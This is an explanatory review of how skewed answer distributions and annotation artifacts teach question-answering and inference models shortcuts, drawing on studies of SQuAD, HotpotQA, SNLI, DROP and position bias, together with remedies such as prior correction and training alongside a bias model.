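# How skewed answer distributions teach question-answering models shortcuts, and how answer sampling changes what they learn

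## Answer priors, shortcuts and the parts of a question-answering system

Question answering is the task of answering questions asked in ordinary language, usually with the help of a text. Systems learn to do this from datasets of questions paired with correct answers, and in most of these datasets some answers are much more common than others. A dataset's answer prior is how often each answer, or each type or position of answer, is correct across all its questions. A model can learn this prior and rely on it instead of the question and the text. This is an example of a shortcut, a rule that predicts the answers in the training data but fails when the data change.

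### Extractive, open-domain and multiple-choice questions

An invented passage reads, "Vera Lind wrote *The Tar Kettle* in 1931, after a winter in Tornby, where she lodged with the shipwright Anders Holm and filled two notebooks." For the question "What inspired *The Tar Kettle*?", the dataset's answer is "Tornby", but a careless reader could choose "Anders Holm".

In extractive question answering, the model receives a question and a passage and marks the answer span, the stretch of the passage that answers the question. For the best-known dataset of this kind, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the paragraph.

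In open-domain question answering, the system gets a question and a large collection of documents, but no passage chosen for it. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) splits the work between a retriever, which selects articles or passages for the question, and a reader, which produces an answer from the question and that selection. The paper's retriever used no machine learning. It compared weighted counts of words and word pairs in the question with those in about five million articles, and returned five articles. The reader was a neural network that scored each word as a possible start or end of the answer. For the question about *The Tar Kettle*, the retriever has to find the passage on Vera Lind, and then the reader has to choose "Tornby".

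The retriever and the reader can fail separately. Chen and colleagues' reader matched a reference answer exactly on 69.5% of SQuAD questions when given the right paragraph, 49.4% when given the right article, and 27.1% when the retriever chose five articles from all of Wikipedia. Those five articles contained the answer for 77.8% of questions, so missing articles explain only part of the drop. Sentences on the same topic also misled the reader, and many questions were ambiguous without the paragraph the crowdworker had seen when writing them.

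The survey *Retrieving and Reading* (2021) distinguishes extractive readers, which pick out a span, from generative readers, which write the answer word by word. The type of reader affects which regularities are easy to learn. An extractive reader can learn directly where answers usually appear because it outputs positions, while a generative reader can learn which words answers usually contain. The division between finding and reading persists in current agent systems. *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026) describes a system whose reading agent has no search tool, because an earlier version that had one went back to searching on 66 of 76 calls.

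Multiple-choice question answering gives the model a list of candidate answers: (A) Anders Holm, (B) Tornby, (C) Vera Lind, (D) Oslo. Evaluators commonly compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters and take the most probable letter as its answer, so the model can have a prior over the letters themselves.

Free-text answers are usually scored by exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that occur in the prediction). If the model answers "winter in Tornby" and the reference is "Tornby", exact match is 0, precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5. On SQuAD's test set, people score 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, losing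 points mostly because they disagree about where a span should stop.

Retrievers need to be measured separately from readers. Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *To Adapt or to Annotate*, use Acc@100, the share of questions for which the answer string appears somewhere in the top 100 passages. This measure can overstate a retriever's success, because a passage can contain the string without answering the question. When they inspected cases in which the string was present but the reader was still wrong, the passage did not answer the question about 65% of the time.

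### What an answer prior can concern

The simplest answer prior is over identity, where one answer, such as "Tornby", is correct more often than another, such as "Oslo". Popular datasets often repeat answers. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) counts a test answer as overlapping if it also answers some training question. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the paper's figures for this overlap, which are 63.6% of test answers in Natural Questions, 71.7% in TriviaQA and 57.9% in WebQuestions. A model that had only memorised a list of training answers would therefore have the right answer on its list more than half the time, but it would still have to pick it.

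How often an answer appears in a language model's general training text also seems to matter. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a small model answering without a passage was more than twice as accurate when over 50 training documents contained the answer as when one to five did. The count includes only documents judged to support the answer to that question, so the result doesn't separate familiarity with the answer string from exposure to the fact.

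A prior can also concern entity type, the class of a named thing. In SQuAD's development set, 12.9% of answers are persons and 4.4% are locations. But models do not necessarily do better on more common types of answer. The simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built reached an F1 of 72.1% on dates, which make up 8.9% of answers, and only 46.5% on common noun phrases, which make up 31.8%. They attribute the higher score on dates to the small number of plausible dates in any passage.

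Models may also learn to rely on an answer's position. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) counted 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers, about 32%, in the first sentence of the passage. SQuAD's creators had deliberately given their model features that favoured common answer lengths and positions. Removing those features lowered F1 only from 51.0% to 50.5%, so the positional prior helped little on the ordinary dataset.

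In multiple-choice data, the prior may be over option letters, and how often a model picks each letter can differ from how often that letter is correct in the dataset. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,000 exam questions in which each of four letters was correct 250 times. llama-30B still chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Models of different sizes trained on the same data showed no consistent preference, which suggests that skewed training data alone does not explain the bias. They concluded only that several factors interact.

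A partial-input clue is a pattern that predicts the answer from part of the input, such as the question without the passage. It can exist even when the overall answer frequencies are perfectly balanced. Suppose a dataset has 500 questions with the word "inspired", of which 450 have a place as the answer and 50 a person, and 500 questions with the word "shaped", where the numbers are reversed. Persons and places each make up half of the answers, so the prior over types is flat. A model given only that word still gets the type right 90% of the time. Balancing the totals does not remove this clue, because the skew is in P(answer | question), not P(answer).

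Some of these clues are legitimate, since "who" does ask for a person. A clue is a problem when it is an annotation artifact, a pattern left by the way people were asked to write or label the data. The usual check is to withhold part of the input and measure how well a model does without it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recommends such baselines and cites a model that answered questions about a film without receiving the film.

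### How a prior combines with the text

Bayes' rule states how much an answer prior ought to count. Write a for an answer and x for the input, meaning the question and the text together. Then

P(a | x) = P(x | a) P(a) / P(x). Since P(x) is the same for every answer, P(a | x) ∝ P(x | a) P(a).

P(x | a) measures how well the input fits the answer, P(a) is the answer prior, and P(a | x) is the posterior, the probability that a good model should output.

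Suppose 80% of training answers are persons and 20% are places, and the passage about Vera Lind favours "place" over "person" by 2 to 1. The weight for "person" is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the weight for "place" is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the probability of "person" is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 67%. The model answers "Anders Holm", although the passage favours "Tornby".

Answering "person" is wrong for *The Tar Kettle* but is still the best policy for the training data, where two out of three questions with evidence of this strength have a person as the answer. The prior determines the answer only because the evidence is weak. If the text favoured "place" by more than 4 to 1, the answer would change to "place", and at 50 to 1 the probability of "person" would drop to about 7%.

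If the model is used on a new dataset, its prior may be out of date. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still in use during an outbreak. The paper defines label shift as a change in P(a) while P(x | a) stays fixed. In the example, pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

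Under that assumption there is an exact correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives in two lines. Solve Bayes' rule for P(x | a) in the old (source) data and in the new (target) data, set the two expressions equal, and treat everything that does not depend on a as a constant. What remains is

P_target(a | x) ∝ P_source(a | x) × P_target(a) / P_source(a),

after which one rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If persons and places are equally common in the target data, the 67% for "person" is multiplied by 0.5/0.8 and the 33% for "place" by 0.5/0.2.

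| Answer frequencies (person/place) | Weight for "person" | Weight for "place" | Probability of "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20, as in training | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 67% |
| 50/50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 33% |
| 20/80 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 11% |

The evidence from the passage is identical in all three rows.

The correction has conditions. Every answer in the target data must have occurred in the source data, since no factor can rescue an answer with a source probability of zero. One also has to know or estimate the new frequencies. And the model's probabilities have to be accurate to begin with, whereas deep networks are often overconfident, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out. The assumption of a fixed P(x | a) is probably the hardest to satisfy in question answering, because a new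 dataset usually brings new wording and new documents along with new answers. (The term itself also varies: Dua and colleagues say "label shift" when the inputs match and P(a | x) changes, which is not the standard definition.)

A more basic limit is that correcting the prior cannot add evidence the model never used. If a model ignores the passage and outputs 80% "person" for every question, correcting it for a balanced dataset yields 50% for each type, which doesn't help. Simple arithmetic can repair a model that combines evidence from the text with an outdated prior, but a model that learned the prior instead of using the text has to be trained again, or trained differently.

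### When a prior becomes a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that works on the training data and on an ordinary test set, split off at random from the same source, but fails on out-of-distribution data, meaning test data from a different source or with different frequencies. The intended solution works on all three. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. It does very well on new images with the same layout but falls to random guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned location rather than shape.

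A randomly split test set shares the answer prior of the training set, so it rewards a model for using that prior. Whether this is a fault depends on what the frequencies reflect. If the answer to 80% of users' questions really is a person, a model that ignores this will be less accurate. Dua and colleagues varied the mix of sampled training answers for a biomedical test and got their best reader from the mix that matched the target dataset. The correlation is spurious when it comes from how someone assembled the data and has no reason to hold elsewhere. Ko and colleagues trained readers only on examples with the answer in the first sentence. They grant that position can help on a matching test set, but object that nobody can guarantee such a match in real use.

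A model can use both kinds of regularity together. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The token was a partial-input clue and the rate was an answer prior. Together they gave reasonable predictions with little information about lungs, but the detector did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

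### Why training finds these regularities

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each reduce the error on some training examples. Answer frequencies are among the easiest things to learn this way. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) show in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks pass through an early phase in which their outputs match the label frequencies and ignore the input. They prove this for deep linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants that do not depend on the input) and observe it in image classifiers and in people who learned a similar task over three days. This happens because every example helps adjust a constant, while only the examples that contain a particular detail of the input help the network learn that detail. According to work reviewed in *Position* (2026), language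 models' predictions also track the frequencies of single words very early in training.

A network that relies on a shortcut early in training can fail to move past it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input agrees with the label in all but a small share of the examples. They prove that a two-layer network learns the third input first and exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, which slows further learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. If the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with roughly enough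 data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions is constant, the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. Consistent with this, *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once the model can no longer improve on the examples the shortcut fits, the exceptions account for a larger part of each update, which in capable models can be enough to overcome the preference for the simple rule.

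Researchers disagree somewhat about how much data it takes to overcome a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues hold that adding data rarely removes the opportunity for one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a learner tries to minimise the length of its rule plus a penalty for each example the rule predicts badly. More data then favours a complex rule once the penalties it avoids exceed its extra length. The two positions can be reconciled because the compression account depends on how many examples the simple rule gets wrong. In the 80/20 dataset, "always a person" fails on one example in five, so its total penalty grows as data is added. But if one option letter is correct in every training question, always choosing that letter incurs no penalty, however large the dataset becomes.

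## Inference and reading datasets that reveal the label without the full input

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. It chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. The format resembles question answering, with the premise as the passage, the hypothesis as the question and the label as the answer. It also makes some shortcuts easy to detect, because a model that gets the right label without the premise is not comparing the two sentences.

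### Hypotheses that give away the label

To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, crowdworkers read photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. MultiNLI, with about 425,000 pairs, extends the method to premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. Since every premise gets one hypothesis per label, the labels are almost equally common. A model that always guesses the most common label is right on only 34.3% of SNLI's test set.

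In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on hypotheses without their premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text using only which words and word pairs occur in it. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% for genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% for new genres, while always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Label frequencies carry almost no information here, so the classifier must have used clues in the hypotheses.

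To find the clues, the researchers ranked words by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) P(label)) ],

which is zero if the word and the label are independent and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The top words suggest how the workers went about the job.

| Label | Telltale words | Probable habit of the workers |
|---|---|---|
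| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a detail or a reason that the caption does not mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Deny the caption, or name something incompatible with it |

Some of these words probably came from the workers' instructions. The sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses mentioned animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and purpose clauses became signs of a neutral hypothesis. Length also helps predict the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, perhaps because workers made entailments by deleting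 words from the caption.

Gururangan and colleagues then checked whether models that read both sentences also benefit from these clues. They called a test example easy if fastText got it right and hard if it didn't, and tested three leading models of the time on each group. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The other two models' scores dropped somewhat more between easy and hard examples.

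They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, but hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording or a doubtful label. A model that used only fastText's clues would get nearly all the hard examples wrong, so DIIN, which got 72.7% of them right, must also have made considerable use of the premise.

Deleting the easy examples from the training data can create new artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue to those labels. Deletion also discards real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the artifacts across labels instead.

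Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%), and matched that baseline on the other four. The largest gains relative to the baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote from scratch. Program-generated text can contain clues too. On SPR, which a program generated from older annotations with templates, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models given the full input (80.6%).

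### Reading tests without the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the same idea to five reading datasets. They corrupted the data and left the models unchanged. For the passage-only condition, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. For the question-only condition, they scrambled the passages, and where the model had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words.

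| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

The Children's Book Test consists of cloze questions, in which a model reads 20 sentences from a story and fills a gap in the next one from ten candidates. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, one model did slightly better without the story than with it (55.7% against 52.5% for verbs, 56.9% against 55.2% for prepositions). These questions are therefore a poor test of whether a model has read the story. Answering without the story isn't necessarily bad, though, since grammar and common phrases narrow down a missing preposition, and would do so in other books too.

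Who-did-What asks for a person's name that is missing from a news sentence and offers 3.5 candidates on average. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models memorised attributes of particular people. If so, the shortcut would partly be a prior over which people are likely to be the answer. The CNN dataset replaces names with anonymous markers to prevent this, and models scored much lower on it without the full input.

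The most extreme results came from bAbI, a set of 20 tasks whose texts a program writes from templates. Passage-only models exceeded 50% accuracy on 14 of the tasks. On one task, a question-only model reached 91%, compared with 93% for a model given both the question and the passage.

SQuAD looks sound by comparison partly because the test's design kept its scores low. In the question-only condition, the model had to find the answer among random words and the answers to other questions. It could have learned what type of answer the question called for and still have scored close to zero. In the passage-only condition, nothing indicated which of several questions about the passage the model should answer. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) report in *STARC* that machines can guess the answers to 47% of the questions in RACE, another well-known dataset, without the passage. RACE consists of multiple-choice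 questions from school examinations.

### HotpotQA and word matching

A dataset can pass both of these baselines and still have shortcuts, because a model can use the question and the passage together and skip most of the reasoning. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found this in HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The model gets those two articles and eight distractors on related subjects.

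One question concerns the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. The first article names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and the second places its headquarters in Mumbai. But none of the distractor articles mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" by searching for the word "headquarters", without identifying Warrier's employer. Jiang and Bansal examined 50 questions that link articles in this way and found such a shortcut in 26.

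They then built documents to block this shortcut. They copied the second article, changed "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaced the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, "Valencia Street Circuit". The copy describes a company with headquarters in Delhi that has no connection to Warrier. Mumbai is still the only correct answer, but matching on "headquarters" now leads to two cities. In 50 examples they checked by hand, the fake answer was never valid. A model could learn to ignore any document whose title appears nowhere else, so for each borrowed title they also added a genuine document that mentions it. The new documents replaced old distractors, so the total stayed at ten.

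The table shows the percentage of exact matches when each article containing the answer had four altered copies. "Evidence marking" means the model also learned to mark the sentences that support the answer. The two-hop model has an extra component that attends to different parts of the question in turn, and it was also trained to find the link between the articles.

| Model | Regular training, regular test | Regular training, altered test | Adversarial training, regular test | Adversarial training, altered test |
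|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Baseline with evidence marking | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-hop model | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-hop with evidence marking | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

The baseline lost more than a third of its correct answers. Near-copies of a relevant article would make the task harder for any reader, so the drop does not measure word matching alone. Still, when a regularly trained baseline failed on an altered example that it had answered correctly before the change, its answer overlapped one of the fake documents 96.3% of the time.

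Adversarial training, which added altered examples to the regular training data, recovered most of the lost performance and only slightly lowered scores on the ordinary test. The recovery was less complete when the number of copies rose from four to eight, and the baseline scored 34.1 with eight copies. Evidence marking helped the baseline even without altered training data, presumably because word matching finds the answer but not the sentence that identifies the company.

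### Frequent answers in DROP and Quoref

The experiments so far mostly concern clues in the hypothesis, question or passage, rather than how often each answer occurs. The two are easy to confuse. In *To Adapt or to Annotate*, Dua and colleagues introduce their experiment on sampled answers by stating that "unanticipated bias in answer prior distribution" can create spurious correlations, and they cite three papers for this claim.

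Two of the three papers, one by Gururangan and colleagues and the other by Jiang and Bansal, don't support that claim. SNLI's labels are almost evenly distributed, and the shortcut in HotpotQA works whether the answer is common or rare. Both papers do support the broader point that models pick up unintended regularities from the way people built a dataset.

The third paper, *Benefits of Intermediate Annotations in Reading Comprehension* (Dua, Singh and Gardner, 2020), does measure a skewed prior. It uses two datasets. The first, DROP, has questions that often require counting or arithmetic over a passage. About 40% of its passages are summaries of American football games, and questions about them helped make 1, 2 or 3 the answer to 18% of all training questions. The second, Quoref, tests whether a model can work out which person or thing an expression refers to. About 65% of its answers are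 names that occur in the first sentence of the passage.

For DROP, the researchers drew 10,000 training questions at random from those with answers between 0 and 9, which preserved the skew, and built a validation set in which each of the ten answers was equally common. For Quoref, they used 5,000 training questions and a validation set with half the answers in the first sentence and half elsewhere. They then compared two ways to spend a small extra budget: buying more questions from the same skewed source, or paying workers to highlight the parts of the passage needed to answer existing questions.

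Confusion loss, reported alongside F1, is the largest singular value of the table that counts which wrong answers the model gave for which right ones. It rises when errors are concentrated on a few answers. Its lowest possible values were 90.1 for DROP and 87.0 for Quoref.

| | Baseline | More questions | Highlighted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, F1 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 28.1 |
| DROP, confusion loss | 101.5 | 107.5 | 94.5 |
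| Quoref, F1 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Quoref, confusion loss | 103.0 | 109.0 | 97.0 |

More skewed data improved F1 slightly but concentrated the errors further, as expected if the model were learning the prior along with the task. Highlighting did better on both measures. On DROP, it also lowered the false positive rate for the three most common answers from 47.7% to 39.6%, while the rate for the other seven rose from 30.4% to 36.3%.

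The evidence is suggestive but limited. At the paper's prices, the extra $250 for DROP bought about 625 questions, only 6% more data, so the rise in confusion loss was measured over a small change in dataset size. More importantly, Dua, Singh and Gardner did not train any model on balanced answers. Their comparison measures the benefit of highlighting under a skewed prior, but not how much the skew itself reduced accuracy. Measuring that requires varying the answer frequencies in training, as the later experiment on biomedical questions does.

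### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a general criterion for which correlations count as spurious. They define a competency problem as one where no single feature of the input gives any information about the label. With two labels, P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word. They hold that tests of language understanding should meet this condition, because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. For example, film reviews containing "amazing" are usually positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can follow a negation or be sarcastic.

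They also model how human bias breaks the condition. Suppose that a word is equally common with both labels, but that a writer associates it with label 1 and throws away a fraction r of the examples where it occurs with label 0. Out of 100 candidate examples containing the word, 50 with label 1 survive and 50(1 − r) with label 0. The share with label 1 is then

50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

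If r is 0.2, the share is 55.6%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it at 55.6%.

To detect such a bias, they compare a word's observed share p̂ for a label with the share p₀ expected without bias, given that the word occurs n times:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

With p̂ at 55.6% and p₀ at 50%, z is only 1.1 after 100 occurrences but 11.1 after 10,000. Gardner and colleagues corrected for testing all of SNLI's roughly 28,000 distinct words, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. The word in the example would cross it after roughly 2,000 occurrences. Because they count a word as an artifact when its deviation is statistically detectable, larger datasets show more artifacts even if the bias of each word stays the same. They found far fewer artifacts in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole dataset.

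The test detects many words that a ranking by PMI would miss because their skew is mild, including "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). To see whether such words affect a trained model, the researchers gave it one-word inputs. For each SNLI label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z for that label to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was only 2.2 points. The researchers note that nobody writes one-word inputs, and that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

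The theory also applies to a common remedy, in which people make small edits to existing examples and relabel them. Under strong independence assumptions, the practical way to remove single-word clues with such edits is to change the label about half the time. Edited yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset came close to that rate, and nearly all of their detectable artifacts disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, the label changed every time, and the artifacts were as large as before. For example, if 60% of the reviews containing some word are positive, and every edit keeps the word but reverses the label, then 60% of the edited reviews containing that word are negative.

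Critics object that some single-word correlations are legitimate. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, works through a toy grammar for reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". "Pizza" may correlate with positive reviews because reviewers like pizza, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment, whereas replacing "delicious" can reverse it. In this grammar, "delicious" would carry no information about sentiment only if reviewers negated it half the time, which would not happen in any ordinary collection of reviews. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word correlates with some label in realistic data, and that deciding which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the subject.

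Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a related distinction using two quantities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change the label, and its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. In an inference example, "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, so even a perfect reader has to use it but should not predict contradiction whenever it appears. Removing information about such words from a model's internal representations made the model considerably worse at the task.

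How much a model appears to rely on a shortcut also depends on the test. The model RoBERTa-large tended to predict entailment when the hypothesis reused the premise's words. On examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the model was still correct 93.6% of the time in MultiNLI, but only 56.2% of the time in HANS, a test set built to expose the shortcut. HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may have caused some of the errors.

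Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to sort film reviews. Their condition that no single word should be informative about the label makes most sense as a rule for designing tests, since it prevents a model from scoring well by relying on single words. It is too broad as a definition of a shortcut because it also covers correlations that hold wherever people use the language.

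### Inference data written by language models

Researchers increasingly have language models write training data in place of crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave three models the original SNLI instructions and a third of SNLI's training premises, and each model generated about 134,000 training pairs. They trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset: naive Bayes, which counts words, and BERT, a neural network.

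| Who wrote the hypotheses | Word-counting classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7b | 80% | 86% |
| Llama-2 70b | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

The artifacts were stronger in all three model-written datasets. GPT-4's came from repeated wording rather than poor labelling. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of them. In a sample, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of the crowdworkers'.

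Some of the same clues appear in hypotheses written by people. A neural network trained only on crowdworkers' hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, compared with 72% of new hypotheses by crowdworkers. Like the crowdworkers, the language models seem to have picked up words from the instructions. "Couch" marks contradictions in Mistral's data, and "someone" marks neutral hypotheses in Llama's. All three models date from 2023 and were given one fixed prompt, and their output was not filtered, so varying the prompt or checking for repeated phrases might well lower these figures.

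## Reading models trained only on answers from one sentence position

Only about a third of SQuAD's answers are in the first sentence of the passage, so a model gains little by always looking there. To test what happens when every answer is there, Ko and colleagues trained models on only the 28,263 training examples with first-sentence answers. They kept the passages whole, so the models still saw the later sentences during training. They then tested the models on SQuAD's ordinary development set, where 3,637 of 10,570 answers are in the first sentence.

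### How far the scores fell

The researchers trained three extractive readers, which give every word a probability of being the start or the end of the answer. BiDAF is an older network that processes words in sequence. BERT and XLNet are newer and had already learned general language patterns from large text collections. Because training on less data also lowers scores, the researchers trained each reader on a random sample the same size as the one-position set for comparison. The table gives F1 on the whole development set.

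| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| First-sentence answers only | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| First-sentence answers, later sentences deleted | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| First-sentence answers, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

BERT's 37.48 is an average over questions answered in the first sentence, where it scored 85.81, and all other questions, where it scored 12.12. BiDAF scored 72.91 and 4.34 on the same two groups, and XLNet scored 87.24 and 16.77. A test set filtered like the training data would not have revealed this gap. XLNet may have done slightly better because it encodes the distance between words, whereas BERT encodes each word's position in the input.

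Larger models do no better. *Single-Sentence Reader* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2023) repeated the experiment with the base and large versions of BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. After training only on first-sentence answers, the six models averaged 91.1 on first-sentence answers and 22.9 on the rest. After training on a random sample of the same size, they averaged 90.3 and 89.8. The large version of RoBERTa scored 22.2 on answers outside the first sentence when trained only on first-sentence answers, while the base version scored 34.3.

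A partial skew also has an effect. Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022), in *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, split SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN articles, into front and back halves at the median answer position. BERT models trained on one half did much better on answers from that half. The difference was larger when the researchers measured position in characters or words than in sentences. Models trained on short answers likewise tended to give short answers.

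### What the biased reader learned

The two controls at the bottom of the first table help to explain the failure. Deleting the later sentences from the training passages raised BERT's F1 on ordinary, complete passages from 37.48 to 81.18, even though every training answer was still near the start of the input. A lack of practice at finding answers further along therefore cannot be the only problem. Training on complete passages also gives the model many signals that later words are wrong, so the biased model had probably learned to reject them. Deleting the later sentences removes those signals.

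Shuffling instead solves the problem by spreading the answers over the whole passage. Ko and colleagues don't recommend either change as a remedy. Answers could still cluster at certain words within a sentence, and a model can't learn to combine information across sentences from passages that have been cut or shuffled.

Ko and colleagues also looked inside BERT, which represents each word as a vector and revises that vector in a series of layers. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between a word's current vector and its initial one, as a measure of how much information about the word remained. In the last layer of the biased model, the similarity was high for the first few words of the passage and lower for the words after them. The similarity also correlated more strongly with the model's final scores than it did in a normally trained BERT, especially in the last few layers.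 They conclude that the biased model relies heavily on the first few words.

That is plausible, but similarity to the initial vector is a rough measure, because a layer can keep information about a word in a different form. Adding a term to the training objective to encourage equal similarity at all positions raised F1 only from 37.48 to 39.96. The uneven similarity may therefore result from the shortcut rather than cause it.

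### Training alongside a bias model

The remedy that worked comes from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. First, one builds a bias model, which predicts the answer from the shortcut alone. During training, its probabilities b are combined with the main model's probabilities p in a product of experts:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

Softmax exponentiates each sum and rescales the results to add up to 1, so this amounts to multiplying p by b and normalising. Training computes the error from p̂ but updates only the main model. At test time, the main model's prediction p is used alone. Where the bias model already favours the right answer, the combined prediction is good whatever the main model does, so learning the same shortcut would do little to reduce the training error.

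Bayes' rule provides a justification. Split the input x into the shortcut features s and everything else, r. If s and r are independent once the answer a is known, then

P(a | x) ∝ P(a | r) × P(a | s) / P(a).

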